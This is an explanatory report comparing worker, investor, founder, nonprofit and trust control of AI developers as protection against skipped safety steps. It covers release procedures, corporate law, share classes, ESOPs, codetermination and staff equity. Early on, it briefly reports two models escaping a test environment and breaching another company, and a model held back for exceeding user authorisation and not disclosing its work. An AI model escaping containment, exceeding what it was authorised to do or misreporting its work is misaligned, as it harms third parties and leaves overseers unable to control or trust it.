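# Worker voting control of AI developers, compared with investor and nonprofit control, as a safeguard against unsafe shortcuts

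## What does it mean to control an AI developer?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and releases them to the public or to paying customers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Legally, controlling such a company means choosing its board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. At most companies, investors or founders hold that power. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation holds it, and at Anthropic a trust chooses most of the board. A company could also give the power to its employees, who build and test the models.

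Who holds the votes matters because safety work takes time and money, and a rival may release first. An unsafe shortcut is a decision to skip, shorten or override a safety step to gain time, money or market position. Would a developer whose employees held the votes take fewer such shortcuts than one controlled by investors, founders, a nonprofit or a trust?

The simplest shortcut is to test for less time. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A faster review is a shortcut only if it misses problems that a longer one would catch, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it does. A company can also weaken a safeguard that costs too much to run. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after two of its models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and breached another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026),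 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company in a hurry could regain that capacity by switching the monitoring off. An executive can also overrule the safety reviewers and release the model.

### The path of a release

A release at OpenAI can serve as an example because the company has published who decides at each step. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages: researchers train and test a model in an isolated environment, then employees use it for practical work, and then people outside the company get access. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

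The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company reviews a model before release. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, for instance in cyberattack or biology. If it has, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

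The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. Under the rules, the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees have no vote under the procedure, but any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and may report a suspected breach of the rules.

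OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. To do so, it must confirm what the rival did, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Whether the change is an unsafe shortcut depends on how honestly the company applies these conditions, and the people applying them are themselves under competitive pressure.

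OpenAI's rules have been changing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk exceeds the accepted level, but refers to the older Preparedness Framework on who decides. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the older framework. OpenAI was still applying it on September 1, when its Astra model became the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

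Later that month, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what the user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave that explanation in a statement quoted in the CBS News article *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company announced the decision without a stockholder vote, and it would not have needed one to release the model either.

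### Where a vote comes in

Corporate law generally leaves ordinary business decisions, such as whether to launch a product, to directors rather than stockholders. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to the law-school text Open Casebook. Stockholders elect the directors and must approve what the textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* calls fundamental acts, such as an amendment to the charter. They also normally vote on a merger or a sale of the whole company.

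Courts offer little help to a stockholder who thinks a launch is reckless. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that judges do not second-guess a business decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted in good faith and with due care. This rule protects cautious and reckless boards alike, and it leaves replacing the directors as the stockholder's only remedy.

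So voters influence a release indirectly. They choose the directors, who choose the chief executive and may reverse the chief executive's decision. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason, but they normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. By the time a new board meets, millions of people may already have the model. The vote probably has most of its effect before a release, since a chief executive who expects the board to reverse a release has good reason not to order it.

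A company's charter can give some of the board's powers directly to other people. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code also lets a corporation make contracts with its stockholders despite the general rule that the board is in charge. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), cites this provision as a basis for veto rights. Staff would need a clause of this kind to stop or postpone a release by vote.

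### Votes, money and share classes

Control rights are legal powers to choose directors or to approve or block company decisions. Economic rights are claims on the company's profits or the proceeds of its sale. An ordinary share carries both, but a company can separate them by issuing several share classes, each with its own voting and economic rights. Anthropic's planned structure, described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (October 2026), has five share classes.

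Delaware law allows a company's charter to let one class of stock elect its own directors and to give those directors more or fewer votes than other directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove them without cause. Lawyers can use this arrangement to entrench a founder, empower a trust, or reserve board seats for staff.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company's conduct affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form changes what directors must consider, but the charter determines who elects them. Weiss doubts that the form adds much, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money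 on safety whenever they can plausibly argue that it pays in the long run.

### Who chooses the directors

Investor control means control by the people who put in the money, and a startup rarely begins that way. Its founders hold every board seat at first, and then, as Weiss describes, the lead investor in each large funding round usually takes a seat. Founders and investors hold equal numbers of seats for a time, often with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept, and investors may end up with a majority. Each new issue of shares also dilutes the founders' votes. Investors can commonly veto strategic decisions well before they hold a majority of board seats or votes.

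Founders can stop this drift by giving themselves shares with extra votes. Elon Musk and other insiders at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, have shares with ten times the voting power of ordinary ones. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* (2026), Gill Whitehead writes that this gives Musk a clear voting majority, and traces the share structure to Alphabet and Meta. Founders can also hold control collectively. At Anthropic, seven people will direct the founders' share by majority vote. The Straits Times contrasted this arrangement with Musk's position in its article *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

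Nonprofit control puts a charity in charge of the developer. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes the business's directors. The foundation's own board has no stockholders to answer to. Whitehead doubts how much this arrangement means in practice, because many of the same people sit on both boards and a good number of them joined after the chief executive, Sam Altman, regained his job in 2023.

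A mission trust works through a special share. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the Financial Express (*Anthropic IPO*, November 2026). Its trustees are mission guardians, people who do not answer to investors and may put the company's purpose above its profit. OpenAI's foundation directors have the same role. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so it needs directors who will do so. A large enough majority of stockholders can dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent, a power known as an investor removal right or a kill switch.

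Under worker control, employees have enough votes, as employees, to decide or block important matters. The usual startup arrangement, in which staff own some stock and vote it like any other small shareholder, does not qualify. In a worker cooperative, the workers own the company and each member has one vote, regardless of pay or seniority. Under codetermination, the law lets employees elect some of the board's directors, while investors keep the remaining seats. A developer could also create a share class for staff. Anthropic plans one with votes on limited matters.

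### Power without a vote

Informal control is power without a vote, such as the ability to withhold labour, money or computing capacity. It may force even a board with every formal power to give way. Weiss notes that investors often pay in instalments, so a startup low on cash has to listen to them, and that a refusal by existing investors to provide more money frightens off new ones. Large technology companies can have informal control because they supply the computing capacity that AI developers need. A founder can have it too, if customers and engineers would leave with them.

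Weiss uses a worked example to show why good intentions do not remove the problem. A mission guardian who cares only about social benefit controls a startup with a single investor. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 units, but the investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, and a closed company has a social value of zero.

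| Product's value without feature | Value with feature | Guardian's choice if free | Guardian's choice under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature | Release without feature | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian has sound reasons for taking the unsafe shortcut, because a flawed product that does some good is better than none. Only a guardian who refused all risk, whatever the consequences, would be immune to the threat, and Weiss thinks such a person would serve society badly. The example assumes that the investor can afford to carry out the threat and that no one else will fund the company. The threat is weaker at the largest developers, because an investor who has already put billions into one would lose that money by closing it, though these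 developers also need the most money and computing capacity.

Staff already have informal power over an AI developer because they can withhold their labour. Worker voting control would add a formal vote, but others would still control the money and computing capacity.

### Conflict failures and competence failures

Even a board free of all pressure can choose badly, and Weiss distinguishes two reasons. In a conflict failure, the decision-maker gains from the risk, for example when a manager whose bonus depends on sales releases a product that harms society on balance. In a competence failure, the decision-maker means well but misjudges the danger. An incompetent board may also overestimate the danger and keep a safe and useful product off the market.

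An executive might take a shortcut, such as dropping a safety test, despite knowing that the test matters or because they honestly believe it is useless. Changing who profits would help only in the first case.

Weiss uses the distinction to argue against mission guardians. Guardians have no money at stake, so they should have fewer conflicts of interest, but they know less about the technology than founders who have spent years on it. They may even overrule founders who correctly say a feature is safe, because they suspect the founders' motives. How much this matters depends on the product. With an AI system that picks targets for nuclear missiles, anyone can see what a loss of control would mean, and the hard part is the engineering. With software that chooses music, the engineering may be easier to understand than the effects on culture, so an outsider with a policy background may judge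 better than the founder.

Weiss compares guardians with founders. Employees fit neither group neatly. Many know the technology far better than a trustee does, and many own stock that a successful release would make more valuable.

### Four tests

Weiss requires anyone who takes control in the name of safety to make better decisions than the people they displace would, and to have enough real influence to carry those decisions out. Each requirement has two parts, which gives four tests for any controlling group.

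1. Does the group want caution? The answer depends on what its members stand to gain from an early release, in share value, pay or standing, and on how dangerous they believe the model to be.
2. Does it know enough? Jain described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra between staying within scope and "laziness" at hard tasks. A voter who has seen none of the test results can't weigh that, and an engineer on an unrelated product may be hardly better placed than a trustee.
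3. Can it act? The group needs a legal right that reaches the decision in time. A right to elect directors in the spring does not stop a release in the autumn.
4. Can it withstand retaliation or replacement? Executives can dismiss employees who vote the wrong way, or leave them out of a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company turn shares into cash. Stockholders can dissolve a trust. OpenAI's board had every legal right it needed when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it reversed itself within five days.

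## How can a company give its workers votes?

A company can give its workers votes through five legal forms: membership of a cooperative, ordinary shares, shares that a trust holds for them, seats on the board, and a special share that carries votes but no claim on profits. Some give each worker an equal vote, while others give more votes to workers with more stock. They also differ in what happens to the vote when a worker resigns or loses their job, which matters to workers who might vote against management.

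### Membership of a cooperative

In a worker cooperative, people have the right to vote because they work there. Members have one vote each. They elect the board and decide major questions, such as whether to change the rules or sell the business.

A company can give its workers equal votes without sharing the profits equally. One current design is the "Cooperative ESOP" (employee stock ownership plan), proposed in *Towards a Right to Shape AI* (2026) by the International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, a mostly academic group that the Spanish government appointed. A cooperative of employees buys shares in the operating company, either gradually or all at once with a loan that it repays from future profits. Each member has one vote in the cooperative, but the cooperative's power over the company depends on how many shares it owns, so the workers do not control the company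 until the cooperative holds a majority. Each member also has an individual capital account, whose size depends on the labour they have contributed.

In a worker cooperative, membership comes with the job, and members cannot sell it. A worker who leaves loses the vote, though the cooperative normally pays out the worker's capital account. This keeps control with current staff, but a manager who can dismiss members can also take away their votes.

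### Ordinary shares

Most technology startups pay employees partly in stock or in options, which are rights to buy stock later at a fixed price. Options carry no votes until the employee uses them to buy stock. Employees who own stock vote on directors and mergers like any other stockholder, with one vote per share. The earliest and most senior employees own the most stock, so they hold most of the employees' votes.

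Employees who leave usually keep the shares they have earned, along with the votes. When they sell, the votes go to the buyer. Tender offers, which make shares valuable to staff by letting them sell, can therefore also reduce staff ownership.

Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, slowed this drain with a share class for insiders. Each Class B share has ten votes, against one for a Class A share. According to the company's 2022 registration statement, only employees and directors may acquire and hold Class B stock, so anyone who leaves loses the extra votes. Ginkgo's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 9 million Class B and 53 million Class A shares outstanding in April 2026. Class B therefore made up 14% of the voting shares and had 63% of the votes.

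Class B holders also elect a quarter of the directors on their own. Their two nominees in 2026 were Jason Kelly, the chief executive, and Reshma Shetty, another founder. Founders who still work at the company count as employees, so a class like this can entrench management as easily as it can give the staff power. Voting power also still depends on wealth, since an employee with a thousand Class B shares has a thousand times the votes of an employee with one.

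### Shares in a trust or plan

In the United States, trusts usually hold shares for staff through an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's stock. A trustee holds the shares and allocates them to employees' accounts, usually in proportion to pay. If the plan borrowed money to buy the shares, some stay unallocated until the company has repaid the loan.

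*Internal Revenue Code § 409* determines which votes the trustee of an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) must let employees direct. If the company's stock is publicly registered, employees direct the votes of the shares in their accounts on every matter, including the election of directors. In a private company, the trustee must let them do so only for mergers or consolidations, recapitalisations or reclassifications of the stock, liquidations or dissolutions, sales of substantially all the assets, and similar transactions. Electing directors is not on this list, so at a private AI developer with an ordinary ESOP, the trustee rather than the engineers would decide how to vote the plan's shares in board elections.

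The law doesn't require private companies with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) to let staff direct the vote on a sale of the company's stock, according to *What voting rights do ESOP participants have?*, a guide from the National Center for Employee Ownership. A company can choose to let staff direct more votes than the law requires.

The trustee also votes the unallocated shares, unless the company's rules require the trustee to vote them the way employees voted theirs. Shares belonging to employees who send no instructions in time are treated similarly. NCEO's *IRS Issues Guidance on Pass-Through Voting in ESOPs* (1995) recounts that the American tax authority held for ten years that nobody could vote these shares, then reversed that position in 1995 and let the trustee decide. When employees do send instructions, the trustee must follow them if they are proper, fit the plan's terms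 and do not conflict with federal pension law, a rule quoted in NCEO's *ESOP Pass-Through Voting and the New DOL Guidance on Proxy Voting*.

According to NCEO's *Who controls an ESOP?*, a trustee who decides alone must act for the exclusive benefit of the plan's participants. Since the plan exists to provide retirement savings, that duty favours decisions that protect the value of the shares. A trustee who wanted to vote out a board for releasing a dangerous but profitable model would probably have to argue that the release threatened employees' savings, not just that it harmed the public.

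Participants in an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) normally get one vote for each share allocated to them, so better-paid staff, who are allocated more shares, have more votes. On the short list of events that require a participant vote, a private company's plan may instead give each participant one vote. The trustee then votes all the plan's shares in proportion to the results.

A departing employee eventually receives the account in shares or cash. If the shares have no ready market, the employee can require the company to buy them at a fair valuation. The employee has at least 60 days to do so, and at least another 60 the following year. The company can spread the payment for a whole account over up to five years. If a developer's share price had multiplied, these buybacks could divert a lot of cash from research and computing.

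### Board seats for employees

Codetermination lets employees choose directors without having to own shares. In the best-known version, Germany's, large companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the managers. Employees elect some of the supervisory board's members.

A German company with more than 500 employees must give them one-third of the seats on its supervisory board, under the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004). Above 2,000 employees, the share rises to one-half, under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976). The boards of these larger companies have six members each for employees and shareholders if the company has up to 10,000 employees, and ten each if it has more than 20,000.

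Half the seats do not bring half the power, because of the way the Act fills the chair. On a board of twelve, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The members try to elect a chair and a vice-chair by a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes.
2. If they fail, the six shareholder members choose the chair and the six employee members choose the vice-chair.
3. When a later decision ends in a 6–6 tie, the board votes again.
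4. If the second vote is also a tie, the chair gets an additional vote and the shareholder side wins 7–6. The vice-chair never gets one.

A united shareholder side can therefore always win, but the employees win if one shareholder member joins them. The rule is stronger in the coal, iron and steel industries, where an additional neutral member takes the chair, as the metalworkers' union IG Metall explains.

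Choosing managers takes longer, because the supervisory board needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss one. If it does not reach one, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a solution, and a simple majority of the board is then enough. The chair's casting vote applies only if that ballot also fails. Employee members can delay the removal of a chief executive by some weeks but cannot prevent it.

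Employees aged 18 or over vote by secret ballot, regardless of pay. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, they normally elect delegates, who elect the board members. On a board of twelve, two of the six employee seats go to trade union representatives and one goes to a member of the executive staff. An employee member who leaves the company loses the seat, but the Act bars the company from treating members worse because of their work on the board.

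Both Acts exempt companies whose aims are directly and essentially "scientific". A pure research laboratory might qualify, but a developer that sells subscriptions to millions of customers would have a weaker case.

Britain takes a softer approach. Its corporate governance code expects the companies it covers to hear from employees through a designated director or a workforce advisory panel, which has no vote. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies may treat this as a token gesture, and cites the scholar Villiers, who dismissed the approach as a "non-starter".

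None of these rules gives the staff of an American developer a seat on its parent company's board. The company could copy the arrangement in its charter, because Delaware law lets a class of stock elect its own directors.

### A voting share without profits

The company can also issue a single share of a special class to a staff association or a trust. The charter gives that share powers such as electing two directors or approving a sale of the company, but no right to dividends or sale proceeds. The association's rules decide who votes. They can give every employee one vote and end people's membership when they leave the company, while the association keeps the share. Employees do not have to buy anything, and investors keep their full claim on the profits.

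The golden share is a closely related arrangement. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that promotes public participation in AI, describes it in its recommendations, *Shared Code*, as a share that an outside organisation holds so that it can "pull the emergency brake" when the company violates its mission in specified ways. Anthropic's trust also exercises its power through a special share.

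### One workforce under different rules

Suppose 1,000 employees own 20% of a developer and outside investors own 80%. Fifty of the employees, mostly founders and early hires, hold half of the staff's stock. Each of these fifty owns 0.2% of the company, 19 times as much as each of the other 950 employees.

| Rule | Fifty largest holders | Other 950 employees | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 10% of votes | 10% of votes | 80% of votes |
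| One person, one vote on the staff's 20% | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| One person, one vote in a cooperative that owns the whole company | 5% | 95% | None |
| Two of seven board seats, with one vote per employee | 5% of the vote for two seats | 95% of the vote for two seats | Five seats |

Under one share, one vote, the fifty have as much power as the rest of the staff combined. Even if all 1,000 employees agreed, they would need the support of investors holding more than 30% of the company for a majority. A united group of investors could normally fill all seven board seats. Some charters use cumulative voting, which lets stockholders give all their votes to one candidate. A group then needs just over one-eighth of the votes to be sure of one seat out of seven, and just over a quarter to be sure of two, so the staff would get one.

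Giving each employee an equal say over the staff's 20% of the votes moves power from the fifty to the other 950, but takes none from the investors. If employees split 600 to 400 and the trustee votes in proportion, 12% of the company's votes go one way and 8% the other. A majority of 501 employees could decide the outcome only in the cooperative, and the workers would have to own the company first.

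The staff's two directors cast 29% of the votes on the seven-seat board, although the staff own only 20% of the stock. They need the support of two of the other five directors to form a majority. Without it they cannot stop a release, but they can read the board's papers and question the chief executive beforehand, which a stockholder with 20% usually cannot do. The staff would keep both seats even if every employee sold their stock.

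### Proposals for AI developers

In *Shared Code*, which was online by October 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project recommends several of these forms to companies that train the most advanced models. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic set up worker-run committees with a say in decisions that management usually makes. It also recommends employee directors on the German model, and cites Ginkgo's employee shares as a precedent because Ginkgo also does risky research. The project says voters should range from elite engineers to testers and support staff.

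The Collective Intelligence Project proposes combining staff votes with councils of experts and ordinary citizens, and with a trust or golden share that protects the company's purpose. It thinks employees alone are not enough, because they may lack the information to decide well and cannot necessarily be trusted to serve the public when a small elite among them stands to make a fortune.

*Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025) goes further and argues for boards that employees control. Griffin says investors put growth first, while a nonprofit does not always prioritize the business and can endanger its survival. Employees know the technology, and they exposed wrongdoing at companies such as Meta, Theranos and Enron. These examples show that at least one employee at each company knew and objected, but not that a majority would vote to stop the wrongdoing, since most of the staff did not speak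 out.

Post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, make a broader case. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies chasing profit and market share are locked in an arms race that works against safety. They favour worker cooperatives and other democratic businesses, and suggest converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership. But they point out that all of humanity has a stake in the technology, "not just the employees of particular companies", and see a strong case for national control or an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. Their proposal depends on changing the wider economy. A single cooperative that still had to outsell investor-owned rivals would face much of the same pressure to release early.

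The Spanish government's committee would require companies to give workers seats on the board: one-third at companies with 50 to 1,000 employees, and half at larger ones. To encourage companies to go beyond that minimum, the committee suggests lowering their taxes as they score higher on workplace democracy. In its example, the corporate rate falls from 30% for the lowest score to 15% for the highest. It also wants lead companies to identify the workers throughout their supply chains so that they can be represented too. At an AI developer, this could extend the vote to the contractors, many of them in poorer countries, who label and check training data. Those workers rarely own the company's stock, so they would have less to gain from a rushed release, though they may also know little about the finished model.

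Another of the committee's proposals would let works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff within European companies, veto AI systems that an employer wants to introduce at work. The veto would not cover a developer's decision to release a model to the public.

Some proposals for shared control leave employees out. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, for example, would give voting shares and board seats to the federal government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*.

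### What investors want for their money

Training advanced models costs billions of dollars, and employees cannot supply that much. If 1,000 members of a cooperative each put in $100,000, they would raise $100 million. They would each have to put in $10 million to raise $10 billion.

Donations have not filled the gap either. OpenAI's founders hoped for $1 billion in pledges when they started it as a nonprofit in 2015, but three years later it had raised only $137 million, according to Griffin. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money.

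A company can borrow without giving lenders votes, but it has to pay them back. The Spanish committee proposes a European public fund that would offer cheap loans and guarantees for employee buyouts, including in AI, with repayment out of profits. This suits the firms the committee mainly has in mind, which are established small and medium-sized businesses with retiring owners, but a developer that spends more than it earns has no profits to repay with. The Collective Intelligence Project sees the same problem with companies under a purpose trust, which usually need positive cash flow to raise money.

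When a company raises money by selling ordinary shares, the buyers get votes too. If new shares make up one-fifth of the company after each funding round, employees who start with 20% and buy none will hold 16% after one round and about 10% after three. New shares don't dilute reserved board seats or a special voting share, but investors can require the company to remove these as a condition of the next round.

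Investors sometimes accept little control. OpenAI's 2019 investors put money into a business controlled by a nonprofit and agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment. When OpenAI needed much more money, it lifted the cap but kept the nonprofit in charge, so the investors gained greater economic rights. Buyers of stock in founder-controlled companies have also accepted shares with little voting power.

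Investors may still be less willing to accept staff control than founder control. A founder with a large stake gets richer when the investors do. Employees with one vote each might prefer higher pay or a slower release, and the investors could not outvote them. Giving employees more stock would reassure the investors, but it would also give employees more to gain from releasing early.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines a similar fear about those who guard a company's mission. Directors whom investors did not choose and cannot remove might damage the company, perhaps without even serving the mission. The paper offers this risk as an explanation for Anthropic's kill switch. Investors in a staff-controlled developer could ask for the same clause, and employees would then keep their votes only as long as the investors allowed it.

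## Would workers who hold votes choose caution?

Employees can use their votes to hurry a release as easily as to stop one. Staff at an AI developer know more than most investors and have stronger personal reasons to fear an accident, but many also stand to make millions of dollars if the company grows quickly.

### Reasons to expect caution

The people who test a model are usually the first to know about its faults. A director may read a summary weeks later, and a stockholder may learn of them from the news. Accountants and salespeople don't have the testers' early knowledge, but they can ask a colleague who does.

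Staff may also feel guilty about harm they helped to cause. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that stockholders care about a company's effect on society only as far as they feel responsible for it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, builds on their theory. An engineer who trained the model has more cause to feel responsible than the manager of a pension fund that owns a small fraction of the stock. Professional norms could strengthen that feeling, as they do among civil engineers, whose codes of conduct put public safety first. But nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so an engineer who ignores such a norm risks little beyond colleagues' disapproval.

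A sought-after engineer also risks less by disagreeing with management. The note describes a booming market for skilled AI developers, in which people who leave a company soon find another job, though they lose the unvested stock they would have received by staying. Office managers and recruiters have fewer other job offers, so disagreeing is riskier for them.

Some employees might favour delay for selfish reasons. A model that automates research threatens researchers' jobs, so they might vote to delay it to avoid redundancy, even if they don't fear an accident.

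### Reasons to expect haste

An engineer at a successful startup often has most of their wealth in that one company, while an investment fund can spread its money over fifty. A release that beats a rival's can add more to the engineer's wealth than years of salary.

Workers also choose employers partly by how they view the risks. Someone who thinks a developer's whole project is reckless rarely applies for a job there, and an employee who comes to think so tends to leave. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020. After the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, the company's apparently most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Where staff vote, each such departure removes a cautious voter from the company they were worried about. People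 who doubt the warnings about AI may prefer a developer with higher pay and fewer rules, according to the Harvard note. If this sorting is strong, staff votes would produce the most caution at the companies that were already the most careful.

A miner who votes for a safer mine protects their own life, while an AI engineer who votes for a longer test mostly protects strangers, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals could attack with the model's help. A worldwide catastrophe would hurt the engineer too, but it would also hurt investors and trustees, so that risk gives staff no special reason to be careful.

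Competition also weakens employees' sense of responsibility. Fried and Reiter expect developers without mission guardians to rush into any profitable opportunity that one with them gives up. An employee who believes this may conclude that voting for delay would change only which company causes the accident.

### The superstakeholder argument

Hart and Zingales developed their theory for companies with many small stockholders. Suppose these stockholders would prefer the company to stay "clean", but a bidder offers a high price because it plans to make the company "dirty" and more profitable. Each stockholder has too few votes to affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who fear such a takeover adopt the dirty strategy themselves before a bidder can. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise profit, so they may do the same without any bidder.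 Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. Their remedies take power away from ordinary stockholders, for example by giving a founder extra votes or giving the company an entrenched board like a charity's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted remedies of this kind, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* contends that they guarded against the wrong people. A private AI developer has few scattered stockholders, while its employees and the technology companies that supply its computing capacity hold large stakes in its future profits. These groups, which the note calls "superstakeholders", want profit as stockholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing capacity.

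The note's claim about employees depends on how the company pays them. In an ordinary business, the pursuit of profit tends to hurt staff, because holding down wages raises profits. People who live on a salary also prefer a stable employer, since they can lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails and gain little if it succeeds. Stock gives them a large gain if it succeeds. AI developers' staff also have less to fear from low wages and layoffs, because rivals compete to hire them. The note concludes that equity leads these employees to push for profit, and that neither a nonprofit board nor public benefit status restrains them.

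The note's main evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. A planned sale of employees' shares was at risk at the time, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was back on track after his return. The note also cites a February 2024 sale that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. It gives the increase as nearly 300%, but the correct figure is about 176%.

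These facts show that employees had a financial motive and the power to act on it, but they could have made the same threat out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of the board. The note says it "can only speculate" about what happened. It also treats employees as a single group, although an early engineer and a recent hire may own very different amounts of stock.

Hart and Zingales's mechanism applies less well to staff votes than to share sales. A stockholder who sells to the dirty bidder personally receives the price but has almost no influence on the outcome, so money outweighs conscience. In a ballot of several thousand employees, one vote has almost no influence on the release, and therefore almost none on the voter's wealth, so an employee can vote for caution at almost no expected cost. The original problem would return if employees could sell their votes along with their shares.

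Still, if the note is right about motives, worker voting control would give formal power to people who already use their informal power to push the company towards profit. Employees paid only in cash would have different incentives, but leading developers do not pay their staff that way.

### How much stock do staff own?

Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), the equity of its roughly 5,300 employees was worth a reported $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

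The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee owns. Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the present workforce arrived after that, when the stock was much more expensive. Options granted up to 2023 let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The company's filing does not disclose what each person owns, and outside estimates depend on modelling. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested stock.

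Stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Calcalist reported that OpenAI expected salaries and benefits to take up 46% of its revenue that year, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook in the year before each went public.

In 2024, OpenAI arranged a tender offer for about 400 current and former employees, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). More than 600 people took part in the next large sale, in October 2025, and received an average of about $11 million each, according to HODL FM, which relayed figures from the Wall Street Journal. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* covers OpenAI's purchase of staff shares in August 2026. The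 details for Anthropic come from The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* and *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026).

| Sale | Total | Price | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion | $210 a share | $10 million per person |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Company valued at about $500 billion | $30 million per person, which about 75 sellers reached |
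| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | Company valued at $852 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Company valued at $61.5 billion | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million, after two years' service |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share, or about $350 billion for the company | Open to selected holders |

An Anthropic employee who sold shares in April received less than a third of the November price. Such experiences may persuade staff to keep their shares, so that more of their wealth depends on the next release.

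### A model of one employee's vote

A simple calculation shows how a stake in the company and fear of an accident might combine. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI developer. An employee favours early release if

E[(1 − p)g − pl] > pc

E is the value of the employee's equity, and p is the chance that an early release causes an accident. The equity gains a proportion g if there is no accident and loses a proportion l if there is one. The last term, c, is the personal harm from an accident, measured in dollars. It includes guilt, a damaged career, harm to the employee's family, and whatever weight the employee gives to the suffering of strangers. The model assumes that waiting would prevent the accident and leave the share price unchanged, and that the employee votes as if their ballot would decide the outcome.

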